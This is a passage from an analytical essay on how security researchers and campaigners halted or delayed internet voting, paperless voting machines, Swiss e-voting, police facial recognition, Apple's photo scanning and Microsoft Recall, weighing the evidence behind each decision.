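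The four also argued that a trial would prove very little. SERVE might appear to work perfectly in 2004 because nobody attacked it, or because an attack succeeded unnoticed. The rule of three is useless if the tester cannot see the failures. CITP Blog's *Report Critical of Internet Voting*, from Princeton University, borrowed the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison of the space shuttle to Russian roulette, in which a man survives the first pull of the trigger and concludes that the game must be safe.

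Michael Alvarez, a political scientist at the California Institute of Technology, was also on the panel and wanted the trial to go ahead. He told The Christian Science Monitor (*New reports cast doubt on Internet voting*) that Americans overseas were among the most disenfranchised voters. The trial would also have tested whether voters found the system accessible and easy to use, and the 100,000 taking part would have been a tiny fraction of the electorate.

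His first point was good, although nobody knew how many votes the postal system was losing. CBS News' *Pentagon Votes 'No' On E-Balloting* reported that nearly one in three registered overseas soldiers did not get their ballots in time in 2000. Government Executive traced a similar claim, that a third of overseas voters could not take part, to a misreading of a small study of soldiers who had chosen not to vote.

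His point about numbers is weaker. Only about one in a thousand voters nationally would have used SERVE, but Florida was one of the seven states, and 537 votes there had decided the previous presidential election. Postal losses and deliberate fraud also affect results differently. Suppose 10,000 people vote from abroad and one candidate leads by 5,200 to 4,800. If the post loses a tenth of the ballots at random, the lead shrinks from 400 to about 360. If an attacker switches 300 votes, fewer voters are affected, but the other candidate wins by 200.

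Michael Shamos of Carnegie Mellon University, another panel member, complained that the critics had presented a table of attack probabilities that was "all just guessing". He took the risks they described seriously but saw no evidence that they were likely, and remarked that nobody had closed all the banks after the first robbery. The four had written that nobody could estimate the probability of a successful attack. Shamos was right that they had not shown SERVE would fail, but a bank finds out when it has been robbed, whereas an election office might not find out that it has been attacked.

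At first the Pentagon said it was confident enough to proceed. Then groups representing many of SERVE's intended users, including Republicans Abroad and Democrats Abroad, recommended against using it. On 30 January Paul Wolfowitz, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed a memo dropping SERVE from the election. The Los Angeles Times' *Web Voting Program Scrapped* quotes his reason, the "inability to assure legitimacy of votes" cast with it. The Pentagon announced the decision on 5 February. The military's own news report, *Defense Department axing Internet voting plans* (Garamone, 2004), added that Wolfowitz would reconsider only if researchers could prove that the system protected the integrity of the vote.

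There is unusually good evidence that the four caused this decision. The Pentagon made it ten days after their report, gave the same reason they had, and reversed a position that officials had just defended in public. The Pentagon had a legal reason to continue, since Congress had ordered the trial, but said it would ask Congress for relief if necessary. The arguments were not new to the project. Shamos said the panel had debated all of them, and the four wrote that the office and Accenture had known about the problems all along. The newspaper story probably mattered because it brought the arguments to someone outside the office running the project who could stop it.

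Stopping the trial also did little harm to voters or the Pentagon. Voters still had paper ballots and fax, though these worked badly, and $22 million was a trivial sum for the Pentagon. Accenture had more to lose, because many states had been waiting for the trial before deciding whether to adopt online voting. It insisted that the internet was as safe as the post. But Wolfowitz's veto covered only his own department. That same week, Michigan's Democrats were voting online in their presidential caucuses, and nobody reported a serious breach.

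### Paperless voting machines

After the disputed count in Florida in 2000, Congress set aside $3.9 billion for states to improve their voting procedures and replace old equipment. Many states bought direct-recording electronic machines, on which voters touch a screen or press buttons and the machine stores the votes in its memory. Most of these machines produced no paper ballot, so if the software recorded a vote for the wrong candidate, a recount would repeat the error.

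*Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues, 2004) examined source code for a widely used machine made by the American company Diebold. The researchers, from Johns Hopkins and Rice universities, included Rubin, later one of the four SERVE critics, and first released the analysis in July 2003. They worked without Diebold's permission, using code that had turned up on an open company website. They found that a voter could make a counterfeit smart card and vote many times, and that every machine used the same encryption key, which was written into the code. Diebold answered that the code was out of date and that the study ignored the safeguards at real polling stations.

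This drew public attention to what the Congressional Research Service's *Election Reform and Electronic Voting Systems (DREs)* calls a "long-simmering controversy". Earlier in 2003 David Dill, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had started a petition that many of his colleagues signed. It asked for a paper record that each voter could check before leaving. Officials could count a sample of the paper records by hand and compare it with the machine's total. If voters checked the paper and officials counted it, even a badly written or hacked machine could give a trustworthy result. Nobody had to prove that the software was correct, so Dill's remedy avoided the difficulty Parnas had raised about missile defence.

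Shamos also objected to paper. He said that if someone lost or replaced it, nobody could reconstruct the election, whereas an electronic machine had a second memory in case the first failed. Freedom to Tinker, a technology-policy blog, reproduced his remarks and disputed them. A second memory protects against a broken chip, but not against a program that writes the same wrong vote to both memories. Paper is useful because a faulty program cannot change it later undetected, so officials have to guard it.

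Disability groups also favored the machines, because a blind voter with headphones could use them to vote alone, often for the first time. A federal law required at least one accessible machine in every polling station from 2006, and touchscreens were the easiest way to comply.

Maryland had already bought Diebold's machines when the Hopkins and Rice study came out. The state then hired a company to attack the machines, and in January 2004 the testers reported "considerable security risks". They said Maryland could still use the machines in its March primary if it made certain fixes. They also recommended further measures before November, including paper receipts, but Maryland kept voting without paper. In 2007 its legislature passed a law requiring paper records but did not provide the money in time, and the state did not return to paper ballots until 2016.

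In California the secretary of state certifies voting equipment, so one official could block a machine in every county. Kevin Shelley used this power in April 2004 after learning that Diebold had installed software the state had never approved. He banned one model and made counties with other touchscreens meet new security conditions. In 2007 the new secretary of state, Debra Bowen, had University of California researchers, led in part by Wagner, try to break into the state's main systems. They broke into every system they attacked, and Bowen limited two of the makes to one machine per polling station, mainly for voters with disabilities. County officials complained that she had given the researchers source code and free access that no real criminal would have. That objection was reasonable for attacks by outsiders, but less so for attacks by dishonest employees or suppliers. Reviewers in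 Ohio that year also found that every system they studied lacked basic protection.

By then most counties had spent their money, so stopping was harder than it had been with SERVE. To stop SERVE, Wolfowitz only had to leave an existing arrangement in place. A county that gave up its touchscreens had to buy a second voting system, retrain its staff and print ballots before the next election, usually without another federal grant. The officials making this decision had often bought the machines themselves, and they would have had to tell voters that the purchase was a mistake.

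There were also many buyers. Suppose objectors have a 60% chance of persuading any one buyer to refuse a system. If there is only one buyer, they have a 60% chance of stopping the system completely. If 20 buyers decide independently, about eight will probably go ahead, and the chance that all 20 refuse is 0.6²⁰, or about one in 27,000. In practice, officials watch their neighbours, so both refusals and purchases can spread.

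Georgia voted statewide on paperless machines from 2002 until 2019, when a federal judge barred their use after that year. The state had already ordered replacements. *The real election tech vulnerabilities in 2026* (Gibson, 2026) names Louisiana as the last state with paperless machines everywhere on election day. Louisiana expected to award a contract for new machines at the end of 2026, more than 23 years after the Hopkins and Rice study.

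Some of the replacements also worry the experts. About 23% of registered American voters live in places where everyone who votes in person uses a ballot-marking device, a touchscreen that prints a paper ballot. The device can print the wrong name, and studies show that voters often miss such errors. A demonstration at the hacker conference Def Con in 2025 showed how an attacker could change the choices marked by one of Georgia's machines.

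Even small fixes are slow when every state runs its own equipment. In 2022 researchers exposed a fault in Dominion Voting Systems' software that could reveal the order in which people voted, and Dominion released a fix the following year. About 21 states were using the software, but there is no central record of which ones installed the fix. Georgia told Gibson it had made no significant software updates since 2019. In 2026 Max Springer, a Princeton researcher, used public records and about $20 of AI credits to work out the order of nearly all the in-person ballots in the Georgia counties he studied. He could match some voters to their votes by using one more public record.

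Gibson found no credible evidence that anyone has used such flaws to change an election result. This is only partly reassuring. Officials can rule out a large error where they properly check paper records of the votes, but Louisiana's machines produce no such records.

### Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland

Ireland's national government bought about 7,500 voting machines from the Dutch company Nedap for about €50 million and planned to use them nationwide in the June 2004 vote. After computer scientists and opposition politicians objected, the government appointed an independent commission, which reported weeks before the vote that it could not recommend the system with enough confidence. The commission had run out of time to establish that the machines counted accurately and kept votes secret, though it had not shown that they miscounted. The government put the machines into storage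 and sold them for scrap in 2012 for about €70,000.

The Dutch had used similar machines for years, and by 2006 about nine voters in ten voted on one. That October a campaign group called We Do Not Trust Voting Computers showed on television that someone with a few minutes' access could replace the chips containing the program. The group also picked up radio signals from the machine that could reveal a vote. The government banned another make because of its radio signals before the November election, and in 2008 it chose paper and pencil for the whole country. After so many years of use, the money spent on the machines was not enough to keep them in service. As in Ireland, objectors needed to convince only one government.

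Swiss cantons run the votes but need federal permission to offer online voting. Swiss Post, the national postal company, had a system in use in four cantons and had developed a new version with the Spanish company Scytl. Diebold's critics had had to rely on leaked code, but Swiss Post published the new version's source code and invited hackers from all over the world to attack the system in February and March 2019.

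The new system was meant to let anybody check the count without trusting the computers that did it. A series of servers shuffled the encrypted votes to separate them from the voters' names. Each server then produced a mathematical proof that it had not added, removed or changed any votes. This proof used commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The server fixes a value in advance and reveals it later, and should not be able to change it in between.

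A common way to commit to a number m is to publish C = gᵐhʳ, where g and h are public and r is a random number that hides m. This is safe only if nobody knows the exponent x for which h = gˣ. Anyone who knows x can pretend that C always contained another number, m′, by revealing r′ = r + (m − m′)/x instead of r, calculated in modular arithmetic. The check still succeeds because C equals g^(m + xr), and m′ + xr′ equals m + xr.

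Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, found that Swiss Post's software used a version of this method in which an authority could know the secret exponents, called a trapdoor. That authority could then change votes and still produce a valid-looking proof. In their published example, votes for options 2, 2, 3 and 7 come out of the shuffle as 2, 3, 3 and 7, and the system's own verification program accepts the proof.

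The flaw defeated the purpose of the proof, which was to catch a corrupt server. The Swiss Federal Chancellery, which oversees national votes, correctly pointed out that the flaw did not let anyone break into the system, since an attacker would already have needed control of a server. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, describes further mistakes, including one in the check that lets voters confirm their votes. The older system in the four cantons also included that check. On 29 March, the government announced that Swiss Post's system would not be available for the vote in May (Swiss Federal Chancellery, *Media releases*). In June it postponed its plan to make online voting a regular option.

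The suspension lasted four years. Swiss Post bought the rights to the software from Scytl in 2020 to develop the system itself, and the government discussed new rules with outside experts. Cryptographers examined the redesign while Swiss Post was still building it. Cortier, Debant and Gaudry found in *A privacy attack on the SwissPost e-voting system* that dishonest authorities could secretly learn how chosen people had voted. In April 2022 the government's examiners reported that the system was much better but still needed substantial work. Three cantons resumed trials in June 2023, for a limited part of the electorate.

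The Swiss government had asked for evidence before and after the suspension, but in 2019 the experts found the flaw when Swiss Post hoped it was nearly finished. During the redesign, they could look for flaws before anyone set a launch date. They also had a clear technical requirement to work towards, whereas the SERVE critics had said no version of that project could work. Swiss researchers and officials still have to accept some risk from infected home computers, but voters can use codes sent by post to check that the system recorded their choices.

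In March 2026 the canton of Basel-Stadt could not open its electronic ballot box because none of the three USB sticks holding the code worked. Swissinfo's *E-Voting-Debakel in Basel* reports that 2,048 votes were lost, nearly all from Swiss citizens abroad, the people online voting was supposed to help. Prosecutors opened an investigation on an initial suspicion of electoral fraud, and Basel suspended its trial for the rest of the year. The canton said that Swiss Post's system was not at fault. The missing votes could not have changed the results, but Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund bleibt trotz Panne in Basel-Stadt auf Kurs beim E-Voting* reports that the Chancellery accepted that the voters' political rights had been violated.

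In April the Chancellery let the other three cantons continue after they reviewed their procedures. Swiss Post held another public attack test in July, and none of the hackers got in, according to Inside IT's *Hacker finden keine Lücke im E-Voting der Post* (2026). The test is useful evidence about outside attacks on the servers, but it would not have revealed the problem with Basel's keys. Experts had found the 2019 flaw by reading the code. Swiss politicians seem willing to continue the trials. Five cantons were running them by November, and Geneva's parliament had voted 78 to 8 to apply to join, according to Inside IT's *Genf will E-Voting-Versuche wieder aufnehmen* (2026).

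### Voting by phone in 2025 and 2026

Estonia has offered internet voting nationally since 2005. In *Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System*, Halderman, Hursti and colleagues (2014) found that 20 to 25% of voters in recent elections had voted online. They recommended that Estonia stop internet voting, but it continued, and by 2023 more than half of its votes were cast online.

In 2010, Washington, D.C., invited the public to attack its new internet-voting system shortly before an election. Within 48 hours a university team had taken control of the system, changed every vote and discovered how almost everyone had voted. Officials took nearly two working days to notice, although the team had left an obvious clue. The city then cancelled online return of ballots for that election. The demonstration had a quick effect because the system was not yet in use and the city could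 tell voters to post their ballots instead.

The idea returned as smartphone voting. The venture capitalist Bradley Tusk funds the Mobile Voting Foundation, which campaigns for it. In November 2025 the foundation announced VoteSecure, free software by the company Free & Fair, and said that "secure and verifiable mobile voting is within reach".

VoteSecure is a form of end-to-end verifiable voting. A voter can use a second device to see what the encrypted ballot contains, and can later confirm that the ballot reached the public list. The check must not give voters proof of how they voted, because they could then sell their votes or be forced to hand over the proof. Many systems solve this by letting voters open only ballots that they then discard. Software on the phone can't predict which ballots the voter will open, so altering any ballot risks detection. But checking one ballot and casting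 another is strange for a voter.

In December CITP Blog's *Mobile Voting Project’s vote-by-smartphone has real security gaps* (2025) raised three objections, and Tusk answered them on NPR, the American public radio network:

| Objection | Tusk's reply | The critic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Few voters will check their ballots | They can enter a code on another device and see a copy | A way to check does not make people use it |
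| Officials cannot settle a complaint that the system cheated | Each place can have its supplier add the procedure it prefers | Nobody knows of a procedure that works |
| Malware can corrupt both the voting app and the checking app | All internet use carries this risk, and polling places and the post fail too | Those failures are usually visible and recoverable, but one person can change online votes invisibly on a huge scale |

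The first two objections are worse in combination. When voters use ballot-marking devices, only about 7% look at the paper carefully enough to notice a changed vote. If the same share checked their phone ballots that carefully and malware switched 2,000 votes, about 140 people would complain, and none of them could prove that their vote had been changed. Officials could not cancel the election on their word alone, because then any 140 people could overturn a result by lying.

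Tusk is right that critics should compare phone voting with postal voting as it actually works, not with a perfect system. For a soldier whose ballot never arrives, an insecure vote may well be better than none. But every other voter shares the risk of a large-scale attack, and most have a safer way to vote.

On 16 January 2026, 21 computer scientists published a joint statement, CITP Blog's *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections* (2026). The signers included Dill, as well as Jefferson and Simons, whose report on SERVE had come out 22 years earlier. They wrote that no known or foreseeable technology could make internet voting secure. They also cited a new way to steal votes in VoteSecure that Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague, two of the researchers behind the Swiss discovery, had described three days earlier. In response to earlier criticism, Free & Fair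 had said that it shared the critics' goals but disagreed about what was achievable when people vote unsupervised. The signers treated this as an admission that all the criticisms were accurate. The passage they quoted does not admit that, although the company's documents do list a hacked phone as "Out of Scope".

A reader asked why the statement left out Estonia. One of the signers replied that Estonians have national identity cards with built-in cryptography, which Americans lack, and that voters there must trust the government and the makers of the cards. The signer added that attackers could still target voters' own devices, and that past success did not guarantee future success. All of this is true, but Estonia's twenty years without a detected attack make it harder to convince politicians that disaster is likely. The experts argue that nobody could reliably detect some of the possible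 attacks, and Estonia's record cannot settle whether they are right.

In August, Sheila Nix, who runs the Mobile Voting Project, argued for voting by phone in *Mail-in ballots are still under attack* (Nix, 2026). She wrote that voting by post had become precarious, because President Trump had tried to restrict it by executive order and the Supreme Court had voted only five to four to uphold counting ballots that arrive after election day. Some Alaskan cities had used a form of mobile voting in April, turnout had risen sharply in a Seattle water-district election, and all the voters in Denver had preferred mobile voting to other methods. These results don't show whether mobile voting is secure. Critics said in December that the foundation's pilots had used ordinary internet voting without VoteSecure's checks.

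Nix also says that election offices would take the votes offline before counting them and print each one on paper. That protects the votes from later tampering. But the voter never sees the printout, so if malware on the phone changed the vote, the office would print and keep the altered vote.

No single official can decide this dispute for the whole United States. Campaigners have taken the scientists' statement to legislatures one at a time, and Coles, of the campaign group Verified Voting, cited it in testimony against electronic ballot return in Maryland. In *Internet Voting is Too Insecure for Use in Elections* (2026), Schneier, who signed the statement, hoped only that it would "hold back the tide for at least a while longer". Nix wants to start internet voting in small municipal elections and expand it as public trust grows. Jefferson and Simons warned against this approach in 2004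 because people would treat a small trial with no detected attack as a reason to hold a bigger one.

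## Facial recognition, photo scanning and screen recording, 2018 to 2025

Critics of electronic voting had to convince ministers, state officials or legislators, because governments decide how people vote. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft did not need any official's approval for the systems in this section, so objectors had to persuade the companies themselves. In 2018 Amazon was selling face-matching software to American police. Apple planned in 2021 to check its customers' photos for images of child abuse, and Microsoft planned in 2024 to record what people saw on their screens.

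### Two audits of face-analysis software

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. Joy Buolamwini worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, so she was an insider at one of the companies tested.

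Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one widely used set of test photos and 86% of another, so a program could score well overall while doing badly on people with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist classified their skin on a six-point scale. The programs were right for 88% to 94% of the portraits overall, but darker-skinned women, who were 21% of the sample, accounted for at least 61% of each program's errors.

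Poor photographs might have explained some of this, since the portraits from the African parliaments tended to be of lower quality. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistent and sharp. On those portraits, Microsoft's program made no mistakes with men or lighter-skinned women, but its error rate for darker-skinned women was 23.8%.

They sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and named them publicly two months later. In *Actionable Auditing*, Buolamwini and Raji (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out.

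| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

For lighter-skinned men, every program had an error rate below 1% in both audits.

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months, and IBM and Microsoft referred to the first audit when they announced theirs. The audit almost certainly influenced them. It is less clear that naming the companies caused the improvement, because nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's programs in 2017, and those may have been improving too. IBM itself reported a much lower error rate for darker-skinned women, 3.5%, but it counted only answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence.

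The companies could answer this criticism by making their programs more accurate, but not every critic wanted that, because a program that recognises everybody equally well is also better at tracking them around a city. IBM assembled a more varied collection of faces from Flickr photographs without asking the people in them. Raji, Gebru, Buolamwini and colleagues (2020) warned that audits of face-processing systems can harm the people they are meant to protect.

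### Amazon and the researchers

Amazon was selling its Rekognition program to police for facial recognition, which compares a photograph of an unknown person with a collection of known faces. Rekognition gives each possible match a similarity score, and the customer sets the threshold for counting it as a match. A lower threshold finds more of the right people but also flags more innocent ones.

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition system, to compare photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots. It wrongly matched 28 members to other people's mugshots (Fortune, 2020). The ACLU had used a confidence threshold of 80%, whereas Amazon recommended 99% for police work. Matt Wood of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud-computing division, replied that nobody should throw away an oven because someone set it too hot and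 burned the pizza (GeekWire).

After the second audit, Wood defended Rekognition again in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He said the researchers had tested an outdated version, and that guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them and uses different technology and training data. AWS had tested more than 12,000 faces from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy. It had also compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a million other faces and found no false matches at the 99% threshold. *Note to Press* (2019), from the Washington think tank ITIF, likewise accused journalists of confusing the two technologies.

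In an open letter that spring, about two dozen AI researchers, including Gebru and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police while there were no laws or safeguards against misuse. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* later reported about 45 signers. The researchers answered Wood that many in their field consider the two tasks closely related, and that developers can use the same photographs to train programs for both. Bias in one was therefore a reason to worry about the other, VentureBeat reported.

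Wood was right that the audit had not measured how often Rekognition would identify the wrong suspect, but his own evidence was also weak. He did not say how many parliamentary photographs AWS had compared, so nobody could use the rule of three to work out how high the false match rate might be despite "no false matches". Those photographs were official portraits, while police often have a blurred picture from a security camera. Nothing made the police use the recommended threshold, either. Gizmodo reported in January 2019 that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer, didn't set one.

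Later that year the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, tested 189 facial recognition programs. Many of them produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The results supported the researchers' general concern but did not settle the argument about Rekognition, which AWS said nobody could download for outside testing.

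### The moratoria of June 2020

Amazon kept selling Rekognition to the police for two years after the ACLU's test. Some of its employees had asked it to stop in June 2018, the month Google gave up Project Maven. Shareholders voted down several proposals about Rekognition on 27 May 2020, two days after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man. Protests were then spreading across the country.

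On 8 June 2020 IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) called this the boldest step yet by a large technology company. On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, which it hoped would give Congress time to make rules. On 11 June Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to US police departments until a law governed it.

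The timing strongly suggests that the protests prompted the decisions. Amazon had known about the research for more than a year and had publicly rejected it, and it announced no new technical finding in June. The three decisions also came within four days, so each company after the first was under pressure to match its competitors.

But the protesters were marching against police violence in general, and few of them were asking for changes to Amazon's software. The ACLU and nearly 100 other organisations had been campaigning against police use of Rekognition since 2018, which had made facial recognition an obvious thing for a technology company to give up. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, Access Now, a digital rights group, credited the halt to years of pressure from campaigners and investors. The research had already influenced Microsoft,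 whose president, Brad Smith, said in April 2019 that the company had refused to sell facial recognition to a Californian police force because the software would misidentify women and minorities too often. The companies probably chose this concession because of the audits and made it that week because of the protests.

The companies promised less than the headlines suggested. The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020) noted that Microsoft was not supplying the software to any US police department at the time, and Smith gave FedScoop no firm promise about federal agencies. IBM had withdrawn only "general purpose" products. In 2023, The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million for a British government biometrics system that would include face matching.

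Amazon extended its moratorium "until further notice" in May 2021, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*. After the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon told Computer Weekly that the moratorium covered only police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations. A former employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold the service to police in the United Kingdom. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reports that Amazon denies breaking its promise.

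The ban was still in AWS's terms of service in August 2026, but a case from St. Louis raises doubts about how well it works. Christopher Gatlin spent about 17 months in jail after a face search on a grainy picture of a masked attacker. The attack took place in December 2020, six months into the moratorium. Gatlin has now added AWS to his lawsuit and says the police used Rekognition. AWS told Biometric Update (*Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*) that it did not know how the police had used Rekognition, because it does not look at customers' data without their agreement. Gatlin has not yet proved his claim, but if he is right, the police broke the ban and Amazon had no way to notice.

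Congress never passed the rules that Amazon and Microsoft said they were waiting for. In September 2026, some members revived a bill that would stop federal agencies from using biometric systems without explicit permission from Congress (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). Meanwhile, police could buy facial recognition from other companies.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

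On 5 August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would soon check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. Google, Facebook and others already looked for such images on their own servers. Apple wanted the phone to do part of the checking so that the company would learn nothing about customers who had no such images.

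The method relied on hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from a file. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so a criminal could avoid detection by resizing a picture. Apple's program, NeuralHash, calculated a perceptual hash, which should stay the same when a picture is resized or slightly edited. A neural network turned the picture into a list of numbers that described what it looked like, and another calculation reduced this list to a 96-digit string of ones and zeros. The phone compared this string with hashes of known abuse images, which child-safety organisations supplied. Encryption hid the outcome from the phone and its owner.

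Under Apple's design, the phone would attach an encrypted voucher to each photo, and Apple could open the vouchers of matching photos only after an account had passed a threshold, which Apple later set at about 30. Two points fix a straight line, three fix a parabola, and 30 fix a curve whose equation has powers up to x²⁹. The phone would hide the decryption key in such a curve, and each matching photo would give Apple one point on it. With 29 points or fewer, every possible key would still be equally likely. Once Apple had the key, its employees would look at low-resolution copies and report real abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports.

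Apple said the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was below one in a trillion per year. If a library holds N innocent photos and each has a probability q of matching by accident, the expected number of false matches is λ = Nq. When the matches are independent and λ is small, the chance of reaching 30 is roughly

λ³⁰ × e^(−λ) / 30!

Apple reported three false matches in a test of 100 million photos. At a much worse rate of one in a million, a library of a million photos would produce one false match on average (λ = 1), and the chance of 30 would be about one in 10³³, far below Apple's figure. This calculation again assumes that false matches are independent, which is doubtful. Someone who keeps 30 almost identical shots might get 30 false matches from one unlucky resemblance. Apple's reviewers would then have found an innocent picture, but only after opening part of a private library.

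This calculation covers accidental matches but not deliberate attacks. On 18 August a programmer published a way to extract a version of NeuralHash that was already present in iPhone software. Within hours Cory Cornelius, a researcher at Intel, produced a grey, meaningless image with the same hash as a photograph of a dog. Neural networks make such collisions easy to find because an attacker can calculate which small pixel changes move the hash towards the one he wants. Others soon made natural-looking pictures with matching hashes.

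Apple replied that this was not the final version and that its servers would check every match with a second, secret hash. Framing someone would have been difficult, because the attacker had to obtain hashes of real abuse images, get at least 30 doctored pictures into the victim's library, and fool both the second hash and a human reviewer. Evading the system was easier. Struppek and colleagues showed in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2022) that small edits could change a picture's hash, and an offender could also switch off iCloud Photos.

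Most critics worried instead that a government might force Apple to add political images to the list, a risk that better software could not remove. The phone would look for whatever was on the list, and nobody can tell from a hash what the original picture showed. Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha of Princeton University had built a similar system, and wrote in the Washington Post that they had found it dangerous for this reason. Apple promised to refuse such demands and to use only hashes that organisations in at least two countries had supplied. The two-country rule is a sensible protection against a single government, but a weaker one against allies acting together or a law that Apple has to obey.

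### The pause and the cancellation

More than 90 organisations asked Apple on 19 August to drop the plan. They also objected to a separate feature that would have told some parents when a young child viewed or sent a nude picture, because it could endanger children with abusive parents. Reuters reported that Apple employees had posted over 800 messages about the plan on an internal channel. By the start of September, petitions from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and other digital rights groups had more than 50,000 signatures.

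Apple paused the plan on 3 September, four weeks after announcing it, and said it would use feedback from customers, advocacy groups and researchers to make improvements. The EFF and its allies held protests at Apple stores ten days later, so the protests cannot have caused the pause. They may have made it harder for Apple to resume the plan.

*Bugs in our Pockets*, which 14 computer security experts published in October 2021, came too late to cause Apple's delay. The experts included Schneier and Teague, who also criticised internet voting. The paper argues that scanning on the phone removes the boundary between what people share and what they keep to themselves, since an update could extend the search to files that never leave the device. It adds that on-device scanning gives every attacker a copy of the detector to study. The experts concluded that no version of the idea could be both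 safe and effective. Apple had asked for time to improve its system, but their conclusion implied that more time would not help.

In December 2022 Apple told Wired that it had abandoned the scanner. The same day, it announced that customers could choose end-to-end encryption for their iCloud photos, which stops even Apple from seeing them. Apple gave a fuller explanation in August 2023, when a new campaign group, the Heat Initiative, asked it to reconsider. Erik Neuenschwander, its director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning everybody's photos would give data thieves new ways in and could lead to mass surveillance of other kinds of content. These were essentially the arguments critics had made two years earlier. The letter is good evidence that Apple had come to accept them, or at least wanted to appear to, but it doesn't show what Apple's executives were thinking when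 they paused the plan.

Child-safety groups had good reasons to be angry. Apple made 265 reports to NCMEC in 2020, while Facebook made more than 20 million. The two services are not directly comparable because Facebook is a social network, but Apple stored a huge number of photos and barely checked them for abuse material. In an internal message from early 2020 that came out in a lawsuit, an Apple anti-fraud executive called the company the greatest platform for distributing child pornography. The British charity NSPCC said that Apple's plan had balanced safety and privacy and could have set a standard for the industry. Victims have a privacy interest too, because strangers keep copying pictures of their abuse.

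Apple did release the warnings about nude pictures, after removing the automatic messages to parents. The warnings may protect children who are being pressured to send photographs, but they do nothing about known abuse images in adults' collections. In December 2024 a woman whose abuse images had circulated sued Apple for abandoning the scanner, on behalf of a possible group of 2,680 victims.

Some evidence also supports the privacy advocates. Early in 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted iCloud data. In response, Apple withdrew the encryption option from British customers. So governments do make such demands, and Apple couldn't simply refuse and carry on as before.

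### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a main selling point of its new Copilot+ PCs, which were to go on sale on 18 June. Recall would save a picture of the screen every few seconds if the screen had changed. The computer would read the text in these pictures and store it in a searchable database, so that people could find a half-remembered web page or message. The database could hold bank details, medical records and disappearing messages. Recall would be on unless the owner turned it off.

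Microsoft stressed, accurately, that everything stayed on the computer, but the main concern was theft by malicious software running there. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, got an early version running and found that the database was not separately encrypted. Windows encrypted the disk, which protects a stolen laptop that is switched off. But the disk is readable once the owner has logged in, so a malicious program running in the owner's account could copy months of activity in seconds. Criminals already used such programs to steal passwords.

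In early June another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published TotalRecall, a free tool that copied the database and picked out the interesting parts. James Forshaw of Google then described ways to read the database without administrator privileges. These demonstrations were unusually persuasive because anyone with some technical knowledge could repeat them, and because they did not depend on an estimate of how likely an attack was.

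On 7 June Microsoft said that Recall would be off by default, and that owners would have to identify themselves with Windows Hello, its sign-in system, before the computer decrypted the data. On 13 June it removed Recall from the launch, and the new computers went on sale without it.

Microsoft then moved the data into a protected part of the computer's memory that other programs cannot read directly, added a filter for passwords and card numbers, and let owners uninstall Recall. Volunteers began testing the new version in November, and general release started on 25 April 2025, about ten months late.

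The changes removed the easiest attack, but the filter missed some card numbers when Tom's Hardware tested it in December 2024. Recall also affects people who never chose to use it, because a user's computer can save messages from anyone who writes to them. For this reason, the messaging service Signal began blocking Windows screenshots of its chats by default in May 2025.

### What the products and the reputations were worth

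Amazon lost very little money by delaying. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the sheriff's office in Oregon paid about $7 a month for its Rekognition searches, and AWS took in about $45 billion in 2020. Amazon gave up possible future sales, but it could keep selling other products and services to the police. Biometric Update reported in October 2025 that AWS was promoting its partners' surveillance tools to police departments, including one that tracks faces in video, in a market that could exceed $11 billion.

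Apple would have earned nothing directly from scanning photos. It sold $192 billion worth of iPhones in its 2021 financial year and had advertised them with the slogan "What happens on your iPhone, stays on your iPhone", so even a small loss of trust could have cost it more than the scanner was worth. In the delay inequality, Apple's cost of delay was close to zero and its possible losses were large. The harm to children from not scanning added little to Apple's cost of delay, because neither customers nor, at that point, the courts made Apple pay for it.

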